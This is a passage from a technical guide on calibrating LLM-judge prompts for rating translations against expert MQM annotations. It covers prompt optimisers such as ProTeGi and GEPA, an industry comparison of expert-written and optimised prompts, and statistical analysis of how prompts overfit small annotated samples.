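| An expert made a slip | The expert overlooked a missing "not" | Correct the rating, keep the original on file and leave the prompt alone |
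| The guidelines are ambiguous | Two experts rate the same English loanword differently, and the guidelines allow both ratings | Have the experts settle the question, then update the guidelines, the affected ratings and the prompt |
| The model lacks knowledge | The judge accepts a product name that the client's glossary forbids | Put the glossary in the prompt, or use another model |

When correcting mistakes in the expert ratings, if the team rechecks only the segments where the expert's and judge's ratings differ, nearly every correction will move a rating towards the judge's, and measured agreement will rise even if the judge is no better. An expert should also recheck some segments where the ratings agreed, without knowing which group a segment is in or how the judge rated it.

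The team can check whether the model lacks knowledge by asking it a separate question. For example, if the judge accepted *Schmalz* as a translation of "chard", the team can ask the model what *Schmalz* means. If it correctly answers "lard", a better prompt may get it to compare the two texts more carefully. If it gets the word wrong, telling it to "check terminology carefully" will not help.

A large disagreement can also have a trivial cause, such as a misread scale. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had open models rate a shop chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 for toxicity, where 5 meant harmless. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.539 with the human raters. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.391, so the model had partly reversed the scale. Replacing the short rubric with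 the full guidelines that the human raters had used raised alpha to 0.644 for Llama, and from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B. On the other two qualities, bias and personalisation, the longer text helped some models and hurt others.

### A case: the wrong level of formality

Suppose the 400 segments include messages from an online shop that addresses its customers with the formal German *Sie*. One source sentence is "You can change your delivery address until 6 p.m." The translation is "Du kannst deine Lieferadresse bis 18 Uhr ändern", which is correct except for the informal *du*.

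| | Marked text | Category | Severity | Points | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Du | fluency/register | minor | −1 | The shop uses *Sie*. The meaning is clear, so minor. |
| Judge | Du | fluency/register | major | −5 | Informal address is unacceptable in a business message. |

The judge and the experts differ only on how serious the error is. The prompt defines a major error as one that "makes the text unsuitable for its purpose", and the judge applied that definition reasonably. The experts follow a different convention that the prompt doesn't include.

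To correct this segment, the team could add to the prompt either "Do not mark 'Du kannst deine Lieferadresse' as a major error" or "The wrong level of formality is a minor error if the meaning is still clear." Suppose the tuning set has 80 segments, ten of which contain a formality error. The experts rated nine of these errors as minor and one as major, while the judge rated all ten as major. The judge is then four points too harsh on nine segments, which adds 36/80 = 0.45 points to its mean absolute error. The instruction that quotes the sentence removes 0.05 points of this. The general instruction can remove all of it, and it can also apply to new texts, where the quoted words will hardly ever occur.

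Even a rule that named only the word *du* would be too narrow, because the informal command "Klick hier" (formally "Klicken Sie hier") contains no pronoun. The rule "Errors of style are always minor" would be too broad. It would correct the same nine segments, but under it even a sentence so clumsy that customers can't follow it would count as a minor error.

With the general rule, the judge now scores the tenth segment incorrectly. The expert commented that the message switches from *Sie* to *du* halfway through and "reads as if two companies had written it". The team could add an exception for texts that mix the two forms, but it has only one example. It should ask the experts whether they would always rate such a switch as major, and add the exception only if they say yes. The team also has to state in the prompt that the shop uses *Sie*. Otherwise the judge must guess which form is right,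 since another client may use *du*.

Before keeping the rule, the team can write a few new sentences with formality errors that involve different words, and check that the judge rates those errors as minor. This takes very little work and doesn't use up any expert ratings.

### What a comment adds to a score

If the team had only the scores, −1 from the expert and −5 from the judge, it would know that the judge was four points too harsh on this segment, but not why. The judge might have found the same error and called it major. It might have found five minor errors where the expert found one, or missed the formality error and marked a correct word as a major mistranslation. Each of these causes needs a different change to the prompt. A team that has to guess is likely to add an instruction such as "be less strict", which lowers the average difference whatever the cause.

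Error spans and categories rule out some of these explanations. The comment adds the expert's reason, and sometimes a fact that the segment doesn't contain, such as the shop's preference for *Sie*. A comment that reads only "awkward" is little more useful than a score. It helps to ask experts to name the fault, give a better wording and explain the severity they chose.

Experts may also change their standards while they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on the output of language models. GPT-4 suggested criteria, the user marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched the user's marks. The nine practitioners who tried it, all of whom used language models in their products, needed criteria to grade outputs but also worked out their criteria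 by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before setting any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some changed earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

The study was small and did not involve translation, but the same thing could easily happen to an expert with 400 segments to rate. After fifty informal messages from the shop, the expert may decide that *du* is a major error after all. The ratings then follow two standards, and no single instruction can match both. As a precaution, the experts should rate a first batch, discuss it and settle the guidelines before they rate the rest. They should then rate the first batch again. Saving the date of each rating lets the team check whether the severity ratings drifted.

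### Revising without expert ratings

Many people skip expert ratings. They write a prompt, look at some of the model's answers, and change the wording until the answers look right. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works. Twenty people, most of them graduate students who used language models daily, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale and revised them at least four times. At the end, each person labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers compared these labels with the ratings from every version of that person's prompt.

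After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine participants, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. With 50 test tweets, one changed label moves accuracy by two points, so some of the individual rises and falls are probably chance, and the small average gain is more reliable. The participants did not notice the problem and rated the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

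Looking at more data seemed to help. Six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round ended with a better prompt, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Reading the model's explanations did not help. Two of the eight people who read them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who did not. The groups are small, and two of the twelve had explanations but switched them off.

The people who read explanations also agreed more with each other on labels, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.333, against 0.193 for the others. He and colleagues think the explanations drew people towards the model's view, which is another reason for experts to write their comments before they see the judge's output.

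He and colleagues also tried to improve the prompts with DSPy, a software framework that includes several prompt optimisers. The optimisers had only the examples that people had confirmed along the way, about 11 each by the end, which is too little labelled data for an optimiser. None of the four methods consistently improved the prompts, and the optimised prompts scored 52.8% to 53.5%, slightly below the 54.6% for the final versions that people had written themselves.

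### ProTeGi: written criticism and beam search

In 2023, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, presented ProTeGi, an early optimiser that automates much of the revision loop. Its name stands for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how to change a model's numbers to reduce its error. ProTeGi replaces it with a written criticism of the prompt. With the settings from the paper, the method runs roughly as follows:

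```
prompts = [first prompt]
repeat 6 times:
    candidates = []
    for each prompt in prompts:
        run it on 64 labelled items and collect the errors
        for each group of 4 errors:
            ask a model for 4 reasons why the prompt
                could have caused them
            for each reason:
                ask a model to rewrite the prompt to fix it
                ask a model for 2 paraphrases of the rewrite
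        add 8 of the new prompts, chosen at random, to candidates
    prompts = the 4 candidates with the best estimated scores
return the best prompt
```

Beam search keeps several prompts in each round, which guards against relying on a change that looks good at first but leads to no further improvement. In a test on three tasks, it reached F1 scores of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88, compared with 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85 when each round continued from only the best prompt.

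Testing every candidate on all the data would be expensive, so ProTeGi spends more tests on the promising ones. At each step t, it tests the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c × √(log t / N(p))

Here Q(p) is the prompt's current estimated score, N(p) is the number of items it has been tested on, and c sets the weight given to exploration. A prompt with few tests gets a bonus, so one unlucky batch doesn't eliminate it. With the same number of tests, this rule found better prompts than dividing the tests equally among prompts (F1 of 0.85 against 0.77 on one task).

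Pryzant and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo on four yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting hate speech or sarcasm. F1 rose by an average of 15.3% over the first prompts, which engineers had written in one quick pass. The researchers took the highest test score among the final candidates, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Test scores peaked after about three of the six rounds, and the researchers suggest that the method may have begun to overfit.

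An example from ProTeGi shows that an automatically written prompt can fit a single item too closely, as a rule that quotes one sentence does. The first prompt asked whether a message was a jailbreak, an attempt to get around an AI system's protections. The judge missed a message that asked about child grooming "for my school project". The written criticism was that the prompt was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming. The new prompt would have caught the missed message but almost no other jailbreak. ProTeGi could discard such a prompt only because it tested candidate prompts on other items.

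### GEPA: reflection and a varied pool of prompts

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is a newer optimiser, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented in *GEPA*. It differs from ProTeGi in two ways that matter for a translation judge. It can use written feedback as well as right and wrong answers, and it chooses which prompt to revise next by looking at individual items instead of the average. In outline:

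```
divide the labelled data into a tuning set and a selection set
pool = [first prompt]
score the first prompt on every selection item
while there is budget left:
    parent = choose_parent(pool)
    run the parent on 3 tuning items
    collect its outputs, their scores and the written feedback
    ask a model to rewrite the prompt in the light of these
    run the new prompt on the same 3 items
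    if it scores higher than the parent:
        add it to the pool
        score it on every selection item
return the prompt with the best average on the selection set

choose_parent(pool):
    for each selection item, list the prompts with the top score
    remove any prompt that another one dominates
    pick one of the rest at random; a prompt that leads on
        more items has a proportionally higher chance
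```

One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every segment and better on at least one. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the selection set has three segments. The figures are invented scores, from 0 to 1, for agreement with the expert.

| | Formality error | Omission | Wrong term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
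| Prompt C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C, which leads on no segment, and then chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A method that always revised the best prompt would choose A every time. B is worse on average, but it contains something useful about terminology, and a later revision may add what it lacks on formality. In a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search.

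Over six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an established optimiser that also selects demonstrations, reached 58.7. The six GEPA runs cost a total of $86. The tasks covered mathematics, answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following instructions and protecting private data, but not rating translations.

For written feedback, Agrawal and colleagues mostly used text that a program could produce, such as a list of the documents that the model had failed to find. They also point out that GEPA can use people's explanations of their ratings, where these exist. For the message to the shop's customer, the feedback could be "The expert marked *Du* as a minor register error; the judge marked it as major. Expert's comment: the shop uses *Sie*; the meaning is clear, so minor." If the model that rewrites the prompt received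 only a low score, it would have to guess the cause.

GEPA adds a new prompt to the pool if it beats its parent on only three items. When two expert raters can differ by 20 points on the same translation, a prompt can easily pass that test by luck, so the selection set is needed to screen out such prompts. GEPA's standard request for a rewrite also tells the model to find "all niche and domain specific factual information" and include it in the prompt. This helps with facts such as the shop's preference for *Sie*, but it may also bring in rules about single sentences. A team could change the request to ask for rules that would apply to other texts, and it should read the final prompt and delete anything that fits only one segment.

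### Expert-written and optimised prompts at Smartling

The most direct test of these methods on translation ratings comes from the translation company Smartling. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, first version March 2026) compares expert-written prompts with prompts from GEPA. The study also covers translation and the insertion of glossary terms, where most differences between the two kinds of prompt were not statistically significant.

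For the rating task, professional linguists had marked errors in translations from English into Arabic, German, Russian, Simplified Chinese, Spanish and Swedish. They used 15 error types and three severities, and commented on each error. About 65% of the segments contained an error. The researchers used 20% of the data for tuning, 40% for selection and 40% for testing. The test set had 1,250 segments, which implies about 625 for tuning and 1,250 for selection. GEPA ran separately for each language, so some sets were small. Russian had 80 test segments and therefore only about 40 for tuning.

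The comparison covered three kinds of prompt on five judge models: an expert-written prompt without demonstrations, a minimal prompt that DSPy built from a short task description, and the minimal prompt after GEPA had optimised it. GEPA rewrote the prompt using a larger model from the judge's family, such as GPT-5.4 for GPT-5.4 mini.

The table gives the results when a single call both detected and described the errors. Detection F1 measures how well the judge recognised which segments contained an error, and the next two columns measure how well it identified the error types and severities. The last column is the Pearson correlation with the linguists' MQM scores. Each cell lists the results for the expert-written, minimal and optimised prompts, in that order.

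| Judge model | Detection F1 | Category F1 | Severity F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 / 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.12 / 0.15 / 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64 / 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.23 / 0.16 / 0.21 |
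| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 / 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.16 / 0.15 |

The expert-written prompts were best at detecting errors with all five models, and their lead was significant with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini and Qwen. The optimised prompts were better at naming the error type with four models and the severity with three, though not all of these gains were significant. With GPT-4.1 mini, the expert-written prompt was significantly better on severity.

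The researchers also tried using two calls, one to detect errors and one to describe them. The optimised prompts then detected errors significantly better than the expert-written ones with every model except Qwen. This was mainly because the expert-written prompts' average detection F1 fell from 0.61 with one call to 0.48 with two, while that of the optimised prompts stayed at about 0.55.

The researchers do not define detection F1 in detail, but if it is the ordinary F1 for segments that contain an error, a judge that called every segment faulty would have scored about 0.79, higher than any of the judges tested.

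The judge's scores agreed poorly with the linguists' overall scores. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 across all the prompts, models and versions. Even at 0.25, the judge's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the linguists' scores.

### What the optimiser was rewarded for

Part of the explanation may be the objective, the number that GEPA tried to raise. In the version with one call, each segment earned

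- 0 if the judge was wrong about whether the segment contained an error;
- 1 if the judge and the linguist both found no error;
- 0.5 + 0.25 × category F1 + 0.25 × severity F1 if both found an error.

The objective does not include the MQM score. Suppose the linguist marked one minor register error, as in the shop's message, and the judge marked one major register error. The objective gives the judge 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. It would give the same 0.75 if the judge had marked the error as critical, even though Smartling's MQM formula deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, before adjusting for the length of the sentence. The objective can therefore penalise a large error in the MQM score no more than a small one. It also ignores where the error is, so it does not penalise a judge for marking the wrong word if the error type is right.

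This fits the gains in naming error types and severities, which the objective rewarded directly. It can't fully explain the low correlations, because the expert-written prompts, which nobody had optimised for this objective, did no better. The formula probably contributes, since one critical error in a short sentence can outweigh dozens of ordinary errors. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the MQM score in the objective, and the result is hard to predict. When Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues optimised prompts for glossary insertion using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, the resulting prompts did not consistently have the best BLEU scores.

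A team that needs accurate scores should still include the score in the objective. It could reward the judge on each segment for how close its score is to the expert's, with a smaller reward for matching error spans to discourage correct scores based on the wrong errors. Nothing in the optimisation preserves performance on measures that the objective leaves out. With GPT-5.4 mini, optimisation raised category F1 from 0.33 to 0.49 but lowered detection F1 from 0.53 to 0.49, even though detection was part of the objective.

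The comparison between the experts and GEPA was somewhat uneven. GEPA had hundreds of rated segments to learn from, while the experts relied mainly on what they knew about translation. But the researchers ran GEPA in its lightest mode and started it from the minimal prompt. They suggest starting it from the expert-written prompt instead, which might combine better detection with better descriptions, but they did not test this. That plan seems more sensible for the team with 400 segments, about an eighth as much data as Smartling had. The team could first fix the common disagreements by hand, then use an optimiser to look for those that remain.

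### Searching settings and learning soft prompts

Some methods choose from a fixed set of prompts instead of rewriting the instructions. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, built 80 prompts by combining five ways of stating a preference with four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to request an explanation or JSON output. With seven open models and several other settings, this made 4,480 possible judges of chatbot answers. To reduce the cost of the search, they tested all the judges on a ninth of the data, the best third on a third of the data, and only the best ninth on all of it. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000, against about $2 million for evaluating every judge by the usual benchmark methods. Such a search can find a good output format, but it can't add instructions outside the fixed set, such as a particular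 client's preference for *Sie*.

Soft prompt tuning goes further by adjusting numbers instead of readable text. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A program places a few extra vectors in front of the ordinary input and adjusts them until the model is more likely to give the human rating, leaving the model itself unchanged. In their study of chatbot answers, Janusko and colleagues used 9,615 rated answers to train 32 such vectors for each combination of model and quality (bias, toxicity or personalisation), and kept the short written rubric.

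The soft prompts improved agreement with the human raters in all 12 combinations of four open models and three qualities. They also did better than the full written guidelines. With a soft prompt, agreement for Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run locally, was higher on all three qualities than for GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Terra, which were given only the short rubric. The main figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tried two starting points for the vectors and reported the one that did better on the test set. Most of the gains held in repeated runs with different random seeds.

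Soft prompts have serious drawbacks for a translation team. They require access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The vectors work with only one model, so a new model needs new training. Janusko and colleagues had 24 times as many ratings as the team's 400, and their judges returned only a score, without errors or reasons. An expert can read a written rule, object to it and correct it, but nobody can read the vectors to check whether they contain a sensible rule about formality or a quirk of the training data.

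## How a prompt comes to overfit the annotated sample

People and optimisers both keep the prompts whose scores agree best with the expert ratings in the sample. Part of the gain in agreement usually comes from instructions that would help on any translation. The rest is overfitting, which can arise in four ways.

| Route | Example | Does a larger sample help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the luckiest of many prompts | The team tries fifty prompts and keeps one that happens to suit these segments | Yes |
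| Adding rules that fit single segments | An instruction quotes a sentence from the sample | Partly, because each such rule then gains less |
| Learning one rater's habits | The prompt penalises English loanwords because this expert dislikes them | No, if the same person rates the new segments |
| Letting test items into the feedback or demonstrations | A rated translation from the test set appears in the prompt | No |

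### Choosing the luckiest of many prompts

Suppose the team has expert ratings of two translations for each of 100 source segments, which gives 100 independent pairs. It tries fifty prompts, and all fifty happen to be equally good: over a very large number of new pairs, each would pick the better translation 65% of the time. On 100 pairs, the measured accuracy of any one prompt varies around 0.65 with a standard error of

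√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.048

The team keeps the prompt with the highest score. The largest of fifty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 0.65 + 2.25 × 0.048 = 0.76. None of this apparent eleven-point gain would appear on new translations. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and pairs.

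| Equally good prompts tried | 100 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Four times as many pairs halve the false gain. Ten times as many prompts, from five to fifty, nearly double it.

Real prompts are not all equally good, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. On a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best of K candidates exceeds its true gain on average by

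(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (2.25 for fifty), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. If the true accuracies of the fifty prompts have a standard deviation of two points, the winner will score about 0.77 on 100 pairs, but its true accuracy will be about 0.67. On 400 pairs it will score about 0.72 and have a true accuracy of about 0.68. More pairs therefore lead to a slightly better choice as well as a more accurate score. Choosing the prompt with the highest score is still sensible, as long as the team doesn't treat that score as the prompt's true accuracy.

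The false gain is smaller when the prompts are similar. Versions that differ by one sentence mostly get the same pairs right and wrong, so their scores vary less. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the best of fifty prompts scores about 0.70 on 100 pairs. However, if those pairs happen to be easy, all fifty prompts will still score too high.

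Pairs that share a source increase the uncertainty. Four translations of one source make six pairs, and a judge that misreads the source may get several of them wrong. If each source supplies m pairs, and r is the correlation between results on those pairs, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 16 sources, six pairs each and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.5. The 96 pairs then carry as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.049 to 0.077. Segments from the same document can have a similar effect, and the team's 400 segments come from only 40 documents.

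A team that tests one change at a time faces the same problem in another form. Suppose a change lowers agreement by two points, and the measured difference has a standard error of two points. About one time in six, the change will appear to help, and the team will keep it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the measured effect of a change kept this way is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, or about three points, so the two-point loss looks like a one-point gain.

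### Selection luck in real searches

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to revise prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on five benchmarks, none of them about translation. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items, which were mainly used to choose the prompt, and by 5.2 points on separate test items. About a third of the gain on the validation items therefore did not carry over to the test items.

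One of their runs shows that a prompt can overfit without containing a bad rule. GPT-5 revised a one-line instruction for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law into a six-step procedure that reads like a sensible summary of the legal test. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the 25 validation items rose from 76% to 96%, but this gain was mostly luck. On the 49 test items, the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36, because seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong. On the 25 items whose failures had guided the revisions from the start, the final prompt scored 80%, the same as the original.

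A small selection set can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of systems that check whether claims have support, two sets of prompts both got 16 of 24 development items right. On 120 new items, their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points.

The loss is not always large. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose its prompt on 24 tasks. On 500 test tasks that shared no topics with the earlier data, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks.

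Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the effect on exam questions in mathematics and law, with eleven open models and two search methods. On average, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of that gap reflects the winner's real advantage over the other shortlisted prompts, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted average over the whole shortlist. They also repeatedly chose a winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full set, and this difference is a better estimate of luck alone. The false gain can thus be far smaller than in the example of fifty prompts, especially when the candidates are few or similar, or the sample is large.

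### A guarantee for prompts fixed in advance

The calculation above gives the average false gain. A team may prefer a margin that the error will rarely exceed. For one prompt, fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that accuracy on n independent pairs differs from the true accuracy by at least ε:

P(difference ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With K prompts, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is no more than K times as large. If the team allows a total failure probability of d, it sets 2K × exp(−2nε²) = d and solves for ε:

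ε = √[ln(2K/d) / (2n)]

For K = 50, n = 100 and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.195. With at least 95% probability, all fifty measured accuracies are within 0.195 of the true ones. A winning prompt that scored 0.76 would therefore have a true accuracy of at least 0.56, which is not very informative. With 400 pairs, the margin halves to 0.097. The formula holds even if the prompts are similar, but only if the pairs are independent and the list of prompts is complete before the first test.

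Revising the prompt after reading its errors breaks the second condition. Suppose the first prompt is right on 65 of the 100 pairs. The team reads the other 35 and adds an instruction for each, quoting the source sentence and describing the translation to prefer. If the judge follows them all, the new prompt scores 1.00 on the sample but still about 0.65 on new pairs. The formula gives a margin of 0.148 for two prompts, but the gap between these scores is about 0.35. The formula doesn't apply because the team used the sample's answers to write the second prompt.

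To restore the guarantee, K must count every prompt the team might have written under any possible results. Suppose each test gives a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether the prompt beat a target, and each revision depends only on the answers so far. There is then one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on. Fifty rounds allow 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible prompts, which raises the margin for 100 pairs from 0.195 to 0.438. A team that reads expert comments learns much more than a yes or no in each round, and nobody can list all the prompts it might have written in response.

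### Prompt length and sample size

One option is to set K to the number of possible texts of the final prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ᴸ texts of L tokens, so ln K is about 11.5 × L. For a prompt of 300 tokens and a sample of 400 pairs, the margin is 2.08. Accuracy can't be off by more than 1, so this margin rules out no possible error. A margin of 0.10 would require about 173,000 pairs.

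Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a more general result of this kind. They count the model as successful on an example if it gives the correct answer a high enough probability. With N independent examples and a vocabulary of T tokens, the success rate on the examples differs from the success rate on all such data by at most

[√(8L × ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 × ln(1/d))] / √N

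This holds with probability 1 − d for all prompts of up to L tokens at once, so it applies however the prompt was found. But covering all those prompts makes the limit very loose. With 400 examples, 100,000 tokens and d = 0.05, it already exceeds 1 for a prompt of four tokens.

They also prove that, with the same 400 examples, a prompt of about 150 tokens can have a gap of at least 0.9 for some model and some kind of data. Together, the two results show that the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for good performance to carry over for every model and every kind of data.

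A team with 400 segments doesn't have to keep its prompt under 400 tokens. For the converse, Yu and colleagues construct a model that treats each prompt as a key to a particular set of memorised answers, but a general language model doesn't respond to instructions this way. Length alone also doesn't show that a prompt has fitted anything. If the team copies its rater guidelines into the prompt before it sees any ratings, the prompt can be very long without containing any information about the sample.

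### The case for generalising from little data

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, support the opposing view. Most of the 100,000ᴸ possible texts are gibberish that no person or optimiser would produce, so counting them all equally exaggerates the risk. A language model can instead assign each prompt a prior probability P(p), which is high for natural instructions and tiny for gibberish. The simplest version of the idea gives each prompt its own share of the allowed failure probability, d × P(p), instead of dividing d equally. The margin then becomes

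√[(−ln P(p) + ln(2/d)) / (2n)]

If each of the K prompts has probability 1/K, this becomes the earlier formula. The probabilities must not depend on the ratings used to measure agreement, but they can depend on a description of the task.

Suppose the team starts from guidelines written before any ratings and adds one 20-token rule. If a language model with the guidelines in its context gives each token of the rule a probability of about 1 in 7, −ln P(p) is about 39, and the margin with 400 pairs is 0.23. For a whole 300-token prompt with the same probability per token, the margin would be 0.86. A short, natural addition to an existing prompt therefore carries a much smaller risk of overfitting than the count of all texts implies, though 0.23 is still wider than most differences between prompts.

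Madras and colleagues tested a related bound by using ProTeGi to write prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which classified online comments as hate speech or not. Optimising only for accuracy produced a 30-word definition with an error rate of 8.7% on the tuning data and 14.1% on the test data. Optimising the bound, with a prior that described the task, produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with error rates of 13.1% and 11.2%. The longer prompt's lower tuning error and higher test error are consistent with overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

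For the short prompt, the bound limited the error rate to 46.8%, using between 150 and 300 examples. This improves on bounds that exceed 100%, but the researchers say it may not be low enough to be useful. The measured test error is better evidence than the bound that the prompt works. A translation judge's prompt, with definitions, severities and an output format, is much longer than four words, so its bound would be weaker unless most of the text came from an earlier source.

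### Adding rules that fit single segments

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe how a prompt changes as an optimiser revises it. It grows longer, and the new rules apply to fewer and fewer inputs. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule would be to list every item before giving the total, while a narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables and not as fruits. They combine the two changes in one measure:

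inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, measures how relevant the rule is across the inputs the prompt should handle. Suppose a judge's prompt has 300 tokens and its rules have an average scope of 0.8, so its inefficiency is 300 × (1 − 0.8) = 60. After many revisions, it has 900 tokens and an average scope of 0.4, so its inefficiency is 900 × (1 − 0.4) = 540. These numbers are invented, because Fu and colleagues treat the measure as a concept and never compute it. Their method, TextReg, uses GPT-4o to reject corrections that look like patches for single cases, favour those that keep recurring, and shorten or generalise the prompt when it becomes longer or narrower.

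They tuned prompts on two reasoning tasks with three objects each and tested them on versions with five and seven objects. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in all cases, and Qwen2.5 7B ran them during tuning. The table shows the average percentage correct over these four harder tests. The fixed prompt asks the model to reason step by step. TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier optimisers.

| Model in the test | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
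|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 43.7 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 52.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 71.6 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 74.9 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt with three of the four models, and TextReg's did better than both earlier optimisers with all four. Accuracy also fell when Fu and colleagues removed any of TextReg's three components. These results support their account, but the tests differed from the tuning in both difficulty and model, so some of the losses may come from those differences rather than from fitting the sample.

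A narrow rule can be right for a translation judge. The rule that a shop addresses its customers as *Sie* is useful for nearly every message from that shop, though for few other translations. The team should judge a rule's scope by the texts it wants to rate, not by translation in general.

Other optimisers have produced larger failures. In *BayesPO* (2026), one optimised prompt included a length limit that probably fitted the six examples used for tuning. The loss on those examples more than halved, but test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. On two other tasks, similar reductions in loss came with large gains in test accuracy, so the loss on six examples could not be used to tell a good prompt from a bad one.

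*MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts tuned with GEPA on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. Luck in selecting a prompt can't explain the drop, because it inflates the selected prompt's score without making the prompt worse. A harmful instruction must have entered the prompt, but it might have disrupted the output format rather than overfit the examples. The test also had only 50 questions.

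Evidence from image tasks fits the same explanation. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) compares six methods, and the one that rewrote prompts around recurring patterns had the smallest average gap between validation and test accuracy. The paper attributes this to no longer writing rules in response to isolated errors, but the method also differs from the others in other ways.

### Learning one rater's habits

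Unlike luck, a rater's habits are consistent. If the expert marks every English loanword as a minor error, while most other experts accept the common ones, a rule against loanwords raises agreement about as much on new segments rated by the same expert as on the tuning set. Another 400 ratings from this expert would only make the rule look more reliable. The gain disappears when someone else supplies the ratings, as it did when Finkelstein and colleagues took their demonstrations from a different rater.

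Whether this counts as overfitting depends on whose judgement the team wants to reproduce. If one reviewer at the client approves every text and dislikes loanwords, the prompt needs a rule against them, but that rule is a mistake if the judge should represent professional translators in general.

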